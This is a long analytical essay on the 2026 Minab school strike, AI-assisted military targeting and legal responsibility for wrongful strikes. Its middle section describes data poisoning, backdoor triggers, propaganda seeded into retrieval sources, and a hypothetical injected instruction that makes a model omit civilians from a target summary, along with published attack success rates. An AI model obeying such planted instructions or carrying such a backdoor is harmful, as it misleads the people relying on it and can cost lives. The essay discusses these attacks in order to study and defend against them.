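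### The UN's findings and the unpublished review

The UN mission published its report on 17 September. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so an errant missile or an attack on the base next door could not explain the damage. This is compatible with a targeting mistake, because the officers who aimed at the building were wrong about what was there.

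Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than negligence because the United States acted despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Reuters also reports that American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from other accounts of the report. If that is right, the old database entry was only part of the reason for the strike. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

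The Pentagon has released much less. Its preliminary findings leaked in March. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command said in May that the full investigation was "coming to an end". An outside general had already submitted findings to Central Command in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which again draws on CNN, reports that by early July the military had still not ordered the detailed DIA analysis that normally follows a noteworthy strike. One source said the analysis could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

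The review was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

### From "human error" to over-reliance

The first reports mostly did not blame AI. The Times wrote on 11 March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other software were at fault, but that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and described a common human error. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists years in advance. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for a long time.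 Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), a legal analysis by Marta Bo, also judged Claude unlikely to be the main cause. But Bo relied on the Times, so this judgment is not independent evidence.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter, says the officials attributed the strike to flawed and outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. EconoTimes, in a more sober summary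 of the same investigation, says that the site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much.

Erfan's headline is overstated. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone, and Bloomberg described Maven as informing a decision that people made. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he too believed a person had made the final decision.

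The March and September accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both start from an old label that people had failed to correct. The officials in March explained where the error came from, while Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it. All of them were anonymous and may have had motives for assigning blame as they did. Officials in the second week of a war had reason to defend a system they were still using, and officials facing an embarrassing review may have been glad to share the blame with a contractor.

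### What is still unknown

No public source shows whether a language model processed this target file. Claude was part of Maven at the time, and it may have summarised the record, helped to rank the site, or had no role. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which conflicts with the Times's account of a more limited role. Neither report links Claude to the Minab entry. The record was wrong, so even an accurate summary by Claude could have repeated the error. The strike therefore provides no evidence about how often language models fabricate.

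It is also unclear in what sense Maven "recommended" the school. The software may have inferred something from fresh data, or it may only have repeated an entry from the old database. If it only repeated the entry, an officer who saw the building in both the database and Maven's recommendations could have counted two reasons to strike, when both came from the same old label. The same thing happened with the "launch tubes" in the invented flour mill file.

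CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. CNN reported that commanders ignored warnings, while Bloomberg reported that staff expected a warning that never came. Nobody has said publicly whether the platform in CNN's report was Maven or another system. The alerts may have stayed in another database, or they may have been general notices about old intelligence when staff expected one about Minab specifically. Bo writes that platforms like Maven include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If so, someone may have switched those functions off or never set them up.

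Over-reliance on software explains very little of the strike if commanders saw a warning about this building and overrode it, but much more if the warning never reached the people who were expecting one.

### What people assumed Maven checked

If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, so Maven contributed to the strike even if every part of it worked as designed. The lack of a warning was reassuring only if Maven would have flagged a bad entry.

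Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets rest on stale entries. A system that flags 90 per cent of stale entries leaves two of them unflagged, while a system that never checks the age of an entry leaves all 20. An unflagged target looks the same on screen either way, so an officer who wrongly thinks the system checks for age will underestimate the risk that the entry is stale about tenfold. Because of the automation bias described in the previous section, the officer may also skip a check they would otherwise have made.

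This kind of misunderstanding is probably more likely with a general-purpose model than with a narrow tool. Users of a vehicle detector know that it detects only vehicles, but an assistant that summarises files on any subject has no such obvious limit. A reader can easily take a summary that mentions no school as a finding that there is no school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has a strong case on the data, since the label came from the government. Whether it also had a duty to prevent staff from assuming that Maven looked for stale intelligence depends on what it told them. The staff had little excuse if the training made clear that Maven did not do this, but Palantir shares the blame if demonstrations suggested that it did. No public document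 settles what users were told. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, so such a check was possible, but this does not show that the company had promised one earlier.

### Does blaming AI hide ordinary negligence?

Some of the best evidence for this objection predates Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was stretched. Much the same problem could also explain the Minab strike.

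Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. The shortage of skilled staff therefore predates Hegseth's cuts, which made it worse. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon reduced its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site.

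Neglected records and understaffing explain more of this strike than Maven does. Planners might well have hit the building even without the software, because the database already listed it as part of a base and Iran's navy was among the first targets of the war. A correct entry on the no-strike list would very probably have saved the school, however fast others worked.

Still, negligence and over-reliance on AI are compatible explanations, because relying on a program for a check it does not perform, without finding out whether it does, is negligent. Maven also affected how much there was to review, because it cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist could have looked closely at only a fraction of the first day's targets.

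In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the AI-supported systems had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. The military did not have to attack targets as quickly as the software could list them. Commanders could have delayed strikes on every site with old intelligence until someone had looked at a recent photograph.

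## Poisoned data and injected instructions

The database entry behind the Minab strike was wrong because nobody had updated it. An enemy can also put errors into a target file on purpose, and language models make this easier because they are trained on text from strangers and process documents that strangers send. Data poisoning means planting false material in a model's training or reference data, and prompt injection means hiding an instruction in something the model will read. No army has publicly reported either attack on a targeting system, so the evidence comes from laboratories, public competitions and propaganda that reached civilian chatbots.

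Suppose this time that the flour mill holds no rockets, and a man in a land dispute with the family in the outbuilding wants an air strike to settle it.

### False text in the training data

The man could publish pages saying that the armed group owns the mill. If a developer collects those pages and its filters let them through, training makes the model more likely to repeat the claim. Months later, an analyst asks who runs the mill, and the model names the group in its usual tone. The analyst has no document to check, because the claim is now spread across billions of numbers in the model, and even the developer would struggle to find the page it came from. One man with a grudge would probably fail, since he would have to wait for the next model and hope it learned the claim, but a government can publish far more and plan years ahead.

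An attacker can also try to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much planted text this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

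Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would be about 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents came to about 420,000, or 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

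Ordinary validation could easily miss a backdoor. Three thousand trials without a failure would be no evidence against one unless at least one trial happened to contain the trigger.

The study falls well short of showing that someone could poison a targeting assistant. The poisoned models produced gibberish, which an analyst would notice, and nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a model describe a mill as a weapons store. The models were also much smaller than today's best. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether one planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They got similar results when they poisoned that later stage instead. A few planted examples taught a small chat model to obey harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared, and adding a hundred times more clean data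 made little difference. This result is more worrying than the gibberish one for an army that tunes a model on examples written by contractors.

Propaganda has reached the archives that developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), audited Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, for pages from the Pravda network. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in large volumes. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000.

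Whether models absorb such material is less predictable. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. But the researchers could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The archive also lacked the text of many pages from a Chinese network because of how the sites were built. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. And a model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when asked about laboratories in Ukraine.

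In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor created by poisoned data. DFRLab's claim that the only fix is to retrain the whole model therefore goes further than the evidence, but an army that buys a finished model can't easily do either kind of training.

### False documents that the model retrieves

The man could get faster results by posting on a few local channels that rockets are arriving at the mill. When an analyst asks about the mill, the software finds the posts and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes that several local sources report rockets there. The links work and the summary matches the posts. The analyst sees that the sources agree and has no obvious reason to suspect that one person wrote all the posts.

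Armies and their suppliers use public posts. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker mention in *Mind the Gap* that the contractor Primer advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from open-source intelligence (material anyone can find).

The Pravda network has tested this route on a large scale. It had about 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with names referring to Ukrainian regions, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Riddle, which covers Russian affairs, reports that the sites publish roughly three million articles a year and have almost no human readers, which suggests they are meant for machines. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, concluded that the network was deliberately getting its content into the data that chatbots retrieve, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western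 AI chatbots* (2025).

Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story 33.55 per cent of the time and gave no answer 18.22 per cent of the time. These percentages don't apply to ordinary questions, because NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network was spreading. Some of the stories may also have had few other sources online, in which case a chatbot would find the propaganda even if nobody had aimed it at chatbots. A small-town mill has the same problem, since a handful of posts could be the only information about it online.

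Retrieved sources are easier to clean up than training data, because the operator can block a site as soon as someone identifies it. In practice, cleanup has been slow. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported in July that researchers were still finding such citations more than a year after NewsGuard's test.

### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

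The man could also get a document into the army's hands containing an instruction for the model to leave out the people in the outbuilding. A language model receives the analyst's request and the document as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the way it works firmly separates instructions from data. It is trained to tell them apart but sometimes fails. If it follows the planted instruction, the analyst receives a summary that doesn't mention the family, although every sentence in it is true and every link works.

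*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted only if the model did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its cheerful summary.

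The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as upper bounds for one-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which real attackers rarely can. However, contestants kept succeeding at about the same rate throughout the competition.

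Later tests gave very different results. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark published in October. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, released in September.

| Source | What was tested | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* | Average across models | 19.6% of runs |
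| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks typed into the chat | 0.05% |
| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks hidden in content | 3.77% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, known attacks, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, attacker trained on the test scenarios | 56.9% of attempts |
| Anthropic | The same, with extra safeguards | 12.8% of attempts |

The last three rows describe the same model, so the result depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In the harder test, an attacking program that had practised on the same 40 coding tasks got 200 tries at each. It succeeded at least once on 38 of the tasks without safeguards and on 36 with them.

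Even that result is hard to apply elsewhere. In the test, Anthropic's safety filters sent about 64 per cent of requests to an older model. Every successful attack went through the older model, and none affected the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The weak point was therefore in the system around Fable 5.1, which an army would probably set up differently.

Models have become more resistant to these attacks. VentureBeat reports that in a test published in February 2026, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try. In September's screen test, only two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, although the two tests may differ. Newer models aren't always safer, though. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded on 26.3 per cent of runs with GPT-5 and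 8.4 per cent with the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-Nano.

The choice of supplier also matters. On the known attacks, Anthropic reports that the best model from any other developer failed 9.2 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and most failed between 24 and 53 per cent of the time. A separate security firm ran the test, but Anthropic had an interest in publishing it, and other developers have since released newer models. If the figures are roughly right, the Pentagon may have made Maven easier to attack when it replaced Claude, unless it checked for this.

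### The case for separate military models

*Mind the Gap* argues that these weaknesses come from the way companies build commercial models. Military engineers normally demand traceability, a record of every component and everyone who worked on it, so they can show that nobody has tampered with the product. A developer that trains on billions of web pages can't provide such a record. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the same problem applies to the people who work on the model. Someone hired to compare its answers could deliberately score them badly, and nobody checking the finished model would know.

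They also argue that an enemy can study a commercial model at leisure. Outsiders who ask it enough questions can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in its training data, recover passages of that data, or copy its behaviour into a model of their own, all without access to the original model's weights. An attack that works on the public version may also work on the military one.

Khlaaf and colleagues also object to the personal data in these models. Developers train on information about civilians that they collect from the web or buy from data brokers, which the paper argues links advertising data to "automated weapons' target lists". It cites a demonstration that combined smart glasses, a face-recognition service and a language model to infer strangers' names and jobs. An army could do the same with people at a checkpoint. DFRLab found limited evidence that models retain this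 kind of detail. When given the names of certain companies, Llama reliably produced their phone numbers and web addresses, apparently learned from press releases.

The danger is probably greater when a model combines records than when it recalls them from memory. Models often fabricate obscure facts, so a target list produced from memory would contain many false entries, but the people on it could still be attacked.

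Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models. They want mandatory traceability for military AI, limits on the sale of personal data that also cover models trained on it, and a study of whether armed forces could build their own models. They concede that purely military models would still make mistakes and could leak their training data.

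Insulation would help most against poisoned training data, and would also deny an enemy a public copy of the model to practise attacks on. It would do little about false posts or hidden instructions, since a military model still has to process the enemy's material. It could also worsen the privacy problem, because a military model needs training data in everyday Arabic, and Unit 8200 took much of its Arabic from intercepted private conversations.

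Their paper also says that attempts to fix these weaknesses had been "to no avail". That claim was reasonable in 2024, but the 2026 tests show that developers have made attacks much harder, though not impossible.

### The liar's guilt and the user's duty

False tips have a long history in war. In December 2001, American aircraft killed dozens of people in eastern Afghanistan when they attacked a convoy taking tribal elders to Hamid Karzai's inauguration. Survivors said a local warlord had misled the Americans about who was in the convoy. The Pentagon maintained that it was a legitimate target.

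If the man with the grudge gets the mill bombed, he has used an air force to murder a family. An armed group might do the same because dead civilians discredit its enemy. In both cases, whoever lied is guiltier than the officer who approved the strike.

But the officer owed the duty of care to the family, who had no part in the lie, so the liar's guilt does not reduce it. An officer who did everything feasible to verify the target and was still deceived has the same excuse as the policeman whom the prankster fooled. But that policeman had seconds to decide and no reason to expect a prank. A staff that plans a strike over several days knows that enemies lie, and the model's supplier may have published how often planted instructions get through. If the staff relies on the model's summary anyway, it knowingly risks other people's lives.

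Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, advises against using these models wherever an injected instruction could do irreversible damage, even though newer ones are much harder to fool. He was commenting on a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts. By the rule for clean trials, that supports a success rate below about 1 in 2,000, but only for attackers no better than the ones who tried. OpenAI has since trained a better attacker, a model that finds such weaknesses so that the company can fix them (*GPT-Red*, 2026). In a repeat of the competition's test, the model succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people, according to IT Brief UK.

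### Classified networks and provenance checks

The usual reply is that military models run on classified networks, which outsiders can't reach. That blocks some attacks. An injected instruction to send files to an outsider would fail because the network has no outside connection. The enemy also can't see which attempts worked, and the most successful attackers in the tests relied on that feedback.

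An intelligence system exists to bring in material from outside, including intercepted calls, captured papers and public posts, much of it produced by the enemy. Any backdoor introduced during training on public text would already be in the model when the army installed it on its network. The enemy can practise attacks on the public version of the model and get some feedback by watching which buildings the army bombs.

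Provenance checks record where each piece of material came from. DFRLab recommends auditing the big web archives and filtering out propaganda before training, which seems worth doing. For retrieved posts, an army could show an analyst how old each account is and whether several posts copy the same text. For an intercepted call, provenance can prove which phone it came from but not that the speakers meant what they said. Two men who assume that someone is listening can pretend that there are rockets at someone else's mill.

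Developers also add filters. Anthropic uses one to inspect what the model reads and another to block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. With both on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in browser tests covering 110 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a similar result for another Claude model, but also cites OpenAI's December 2025 statement that the problem may never be fully solved.

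The second filter would help less with a target file. It can stop a model from sending an email or deleting a record, but leaving a family out of a paragraph isn't an action that software can block. The fixed search that guards against sycophancy would help here too, because ordinary search software doesn't follow instructions in the text it searches.

### Corroboration and human analysts

Requiring several sources to agree is an old defence against lies, but it fails if one liar can write all the sources. Suppose each source reports rockets at 45 per cent of the sites that hold them and, by mistake, at 5 per cent of the sites that don't. One report then multiplies the odds that a site holds rockets by 9, and three independent reports multiply them by 729.

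Now suppose an enemy plants all three reports at one innocent site in every hundred. Three matching reports would then appear at about 1 per cent of innocent sites and 9 per cent of real ones, so they would multiply the odds by only 9, as a single honest report would. If the enemy did this at one innocent site in ten, three matching reports would be slightly more common at innocent sites than at real ones, so they would not be evidence of rockets.

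A language model makes this deception easier, because it can write three posts in different styles in a few seconds. An army therefore needs at least one source that the enemy can't add to or alter, such as its own drone footage of the yard. Someone should also look at the footage directly, since a model that had followed a hidden instruction could leave the drone log out of its summary.

Defenders of military AI can also argue that human analysts are deceived. The Afghan convoy case supports this argument, and the Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI-made fakes and disinformation are making intelligence harder for anyone to validate. A false post about rockets might well fool an analyst as easily as a model.

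A model may obey a hidden instruction that would make an analyst suspicious. An analyst who found "do not mention the family" in a captured letter would trust the letter less and become more interested in the family. Analysts also differ from one another, so a lie that fools one may not fool another, but every copy of a model is likely to share the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so checking the output with another company's model may not help much.

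Models have one advantage over human analysts here, because testers can attack a model thousands of times before it reaches a headquarters and train it to resist the attacks they find. An army could hire people to plant false posts and hidden instructions in a copy of its own system, then count how many are still undetected when an officer signs the target file.

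## Who answers for a wrongful strike

We usually blame people only for what they knew, or should have known, and could have acted on. An officer who signs a target file because of a model's summary may never have seen the fact that would have stopped the strike. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for the worry that nobody, including the officer who signed, would then be fairly to blame.

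### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the problem of who is responsible for what learning machines do. People can fairly be held responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so control passes from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

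A machine that changes its own rules as it works fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker couldn't have predicted this, and nobody else had enough control to prevent it. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

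Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned a similar thought into an argument against autonomous weapons:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does, because they could neither predict nor control its choices.
3. The commander cannot either, for lack of control.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
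5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The first premise rests on respect for the dead. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise allows for accidents and rules out only weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to identify someone responsible.

With decision support, premise 3 looks false because the commander does choose the target. Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but described a pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame. Matthias adds that people can't supervise a machine that has information they lack or works too fast for them to follow. An officer who reads one page from a model that has searched months of reports is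 at that kind of disadvantage.

*Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, claims that officers who approve AI-generated targets verify nothing, because they can't inspect the system's reasoning. This claim is too strong. Officers can't inspect a human analyst's reasoning either, but they can read the records the analyst relied on. They can check a model's summary the same way if they have the records and enough time.

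Language models also differ from Matthias's lifts. Most don't learn during use, and their weights change only when the developer issues a new version. They are hard to predict mainly because people can give them almost any input. They have no manual in Matthias's sense, because nobody has specified what a general-purpose model will do with an intelligence file.

### A dropped caveat

Suppose an informant says that an armed group assembles rockets at the flour mill. The officer who takes the report adds that the informant has not been inside since March. In June a model condenses the eleven-page file to one page and writes, "An informant with a good record reports rocket assembly at the mill." That is true, but it omits the officer's caveat. An analyst forwards the page, and the commander reads it for six minutes and approves the strike. The group left in April, and the bomb kills a family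 in the outbuilding.

| | Could foresee | Could control | Could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Nothing about targeting | A tiny part of the training | Only their own contribution |
| Developer | That summaries sometimes drop caveats | Training, published limits, contract terms | Its own tests, but perhaps not classified use |
| Integrator | What kinds of file the model would summarise | Prompts, page layout, links to originals | The whole system before delivery |
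| Procurement officials | That nobody had validated the model for this task | Whether to buy it, and on what terms | Any test results they asked for |
| Analyst | That a summary may be incomplete | What reached the commander | The original report, given access and time |
| Commander | The same | The strike | Whatever they asked to see |

The data suppliers include people who wrote web pages and people who compared the model's answers. Some of those who compared answers may have preferred short, confident summaries, but none could have connected that preference with a bombing. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes a more culpable case, in which a developer trains a targeting system on pictures chosen out of prejudice about who is likely to be a terrorist. Such a charge is easier to make against the builder of a purpose-built classifier than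 against someone who contributed a small part of a general model's training data.

The developer trained the model for no particular military task, so it never decided how the model should handle an informant's report. It may also be unable to see how the model behaves once deployed. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company was trying to show that it could not interfere with military operations, but a developer without that visibility also can't notice when the model's summaries leave out caveats.

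A model's developer has less of an excuse for a wrongful strike than it may seem. Anthropic has itself listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the government's uses of Claude, and a developer that knows this can test how often its model drops caveats from long unclassified reports. Sparrow argues that makers who disclose a weapon's limits pass responsibility to those who deploy it anyway. That seems right if the disclosure is specific. A buyer can do almost nothing with a warning that "the model can make mistakes", but would have reason to change its procedure if told that the model drops one caveat in fifty from files of the length it uses.

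The integrator, which connects the model to the army's data, was better placed to prevent this error. It could have displayed the informant's report beside the one-page summary, or tested whether summarising removed dates and doubts. Palantir's defence over Minab was that it is not responsible for the underlying data, but that would not help here because the data were correct.

Investigators may still focus on the analyst. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites research on aviation accidents in which automated systems did much of the flying but the nearest human operators still got the blame. Bo also mentions "forced errors", mistakes people make because earlier choices in the system left them little alternative. If the analyst could not open the original report, or had only twenty seconds per file, the dropped caveat led to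 a forced error. An analyst who could easily open the report and had ten minutes to check it has a much weaker excuse.

### Command responsibility

A common reply is that military law already deals with this through command responsibility. Superiors are criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat decision-support software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to intervene when it went wrong and ensure it was properly designed and tested, much as they must train soldiers. Any discipline would fall on the people behind the software. Because "should have known" is a negligence standard, prosecutors would not have to prove that the commander meant to kill civilians.

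The doctrine of command responsibility is a poor fit for AI targeting. An article on the website Rethinking SLIC notes that the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a machine that can't have a guilty mind may be unable to commit one. If the human analyst involved in the strike made an honest mistake, there may be no crime by a human subordinate either. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders. But command responsibility depends on effective control, the practical ability to prevent or punish a crime, and a developer who can't observe or stop the system lacks that ability.

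Roff (2022) argues that commanders can't meet the "should have known" standard when AI systems are doing many tasks at once, and proposes judging whether they acted reasonably, with armies obliged to train and support them. The first claim is too strong when applied to a summary. A commander can know that a one-page summary leaves out parts of an eleven-page file without foreseeing this particular omission. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024) takes a more moderate view than Roff, finding the doctrine sound in theory and worrying in practice, but not so worrying that courts should abandon it.

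The commander at the mill ordered the attack rather than overseeing someone else's, and so had their own duty to verify the target. Asking when the informant was last inside takes a few seconds, and it was a reasonable question before a planned strike on a building. On this view the commander is blameworthy, and so is the analyst if they could have consulted the original report.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) notes that the law judges targeting decisions by what a "reasonable commander" would do, which leaves officers considerable room for judgment. This standard could weaken over time. If every headquarters works from one-page summaries, relying on them may start to look reasonable even if they often mislead.

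AI involvement does not always make blame hard to assign. In late 2023, according to Scharf and Bazzy, Israeli forces used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari from intercepted calls. Officers approved the strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy present this as a case of AI complicating accountability, but the tool only estimated Biari's location, and the officers still had to decide the hardest question, which was whether killing one man justified that much expected harm.

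### Blame without a crime

Someone can be morally to blame for the deaths at the mill without being guilty of a war crime. Bo, writing about Minab for the Asser Institute, explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Failing to ask one question about an informant probably isn't gross enough to be such evidence, so a criminal court might well convict nobody.

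Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar to whom Bo's 2025 article replies, thinks this objection is not specific to AI, because soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished. He thinks the gap matters only if machines make it larger. Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable, and expects the law to focus more on failures to supervise and on knowingly taking risks. Heller's comparison is fair for a single strike, because a human assistant who dropped the caveat would probably escape conviction too. But a model's bad habit can affect every file in a headquarters, not just the files one assistant would handle.

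One way to close the gap would be strict liability, which means convicting people without proof of fault. A commander would then be guilty even after asking every sensible question. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability because international criminal law treats a guilty mind as essential to serious crimes. Strict liability would also produce the injustice Sparrow feared, by punishing officers for things they could not control.

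They propose instead to convict people as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Their model is the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel who knowingly contributed to an attack on the village of Bogoro without carrying out the crimes himself. On this view, if the integrator had seen caveats disappear in tests and hidden the results, it would be the most blameworthy party. The comparison is strained, however, because Katanga helped a group that was committing crimes, whereas the integrator helped an army that was trying to hit rockets.

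### The choice to deploy

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still to blame for driving. Similarly, officials who have a model work on target files without measuring how often it drops caveats may share the blame for the strike on the mill, even if they had never heard of the mill. This reply does not require treating the model as a digital subordinate, and it matches Wolf's view that the duty to verify targets already applies when an army chooses how to sort them.

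Matthias would object that statistics don't give anyone control over a particular outcome. He says in a footnote that knowing 97 per cent of lifts perform well doesn't settle who is responsible. But people can be responsible for imposing a risk without knowing whom it will harm. Sparrow agrees in the case of artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts that some shells may land off target. He resists extending this reasoning to weapons that really choose their own targets, but a model that summarises a file is much closer to artillery in this respect.

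On this view, procurement officials are to blame if they bought the system without suitable tests, and so are commanders who used it knowing this. Anyone who ordered them to hurry also shares some of the blame. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving slowly was the greater risk. Officials who skipped a test because of such an order have a partial excuse that the person who gave it lacks.

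Now suppose that the army had tested the system on thousands of files, found that it dropped an important caveat once in 1,000, and trained its analysts to check the originals, but still bombed the mill because the analysts missed one of these rare failures. Perhaps nobody would be to blame. That would be a real gap in responsibility, but similar to the one left when a well-made shell misfires, and Sparrow's argument allows for such accidents. The gap is therefore widest when an army has been careful, because people can be blamed for skipping the tests.

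### What the state owes

Even where no individual is at fault, the surviving relatives could still seek redress from the state. SIPRI (2022) treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two central legal routes to accountability. State responsibility does not generally depend on convicting anyone. The commander acted for the state, so if the strike broke international law, the state is responsible and must make reparation.

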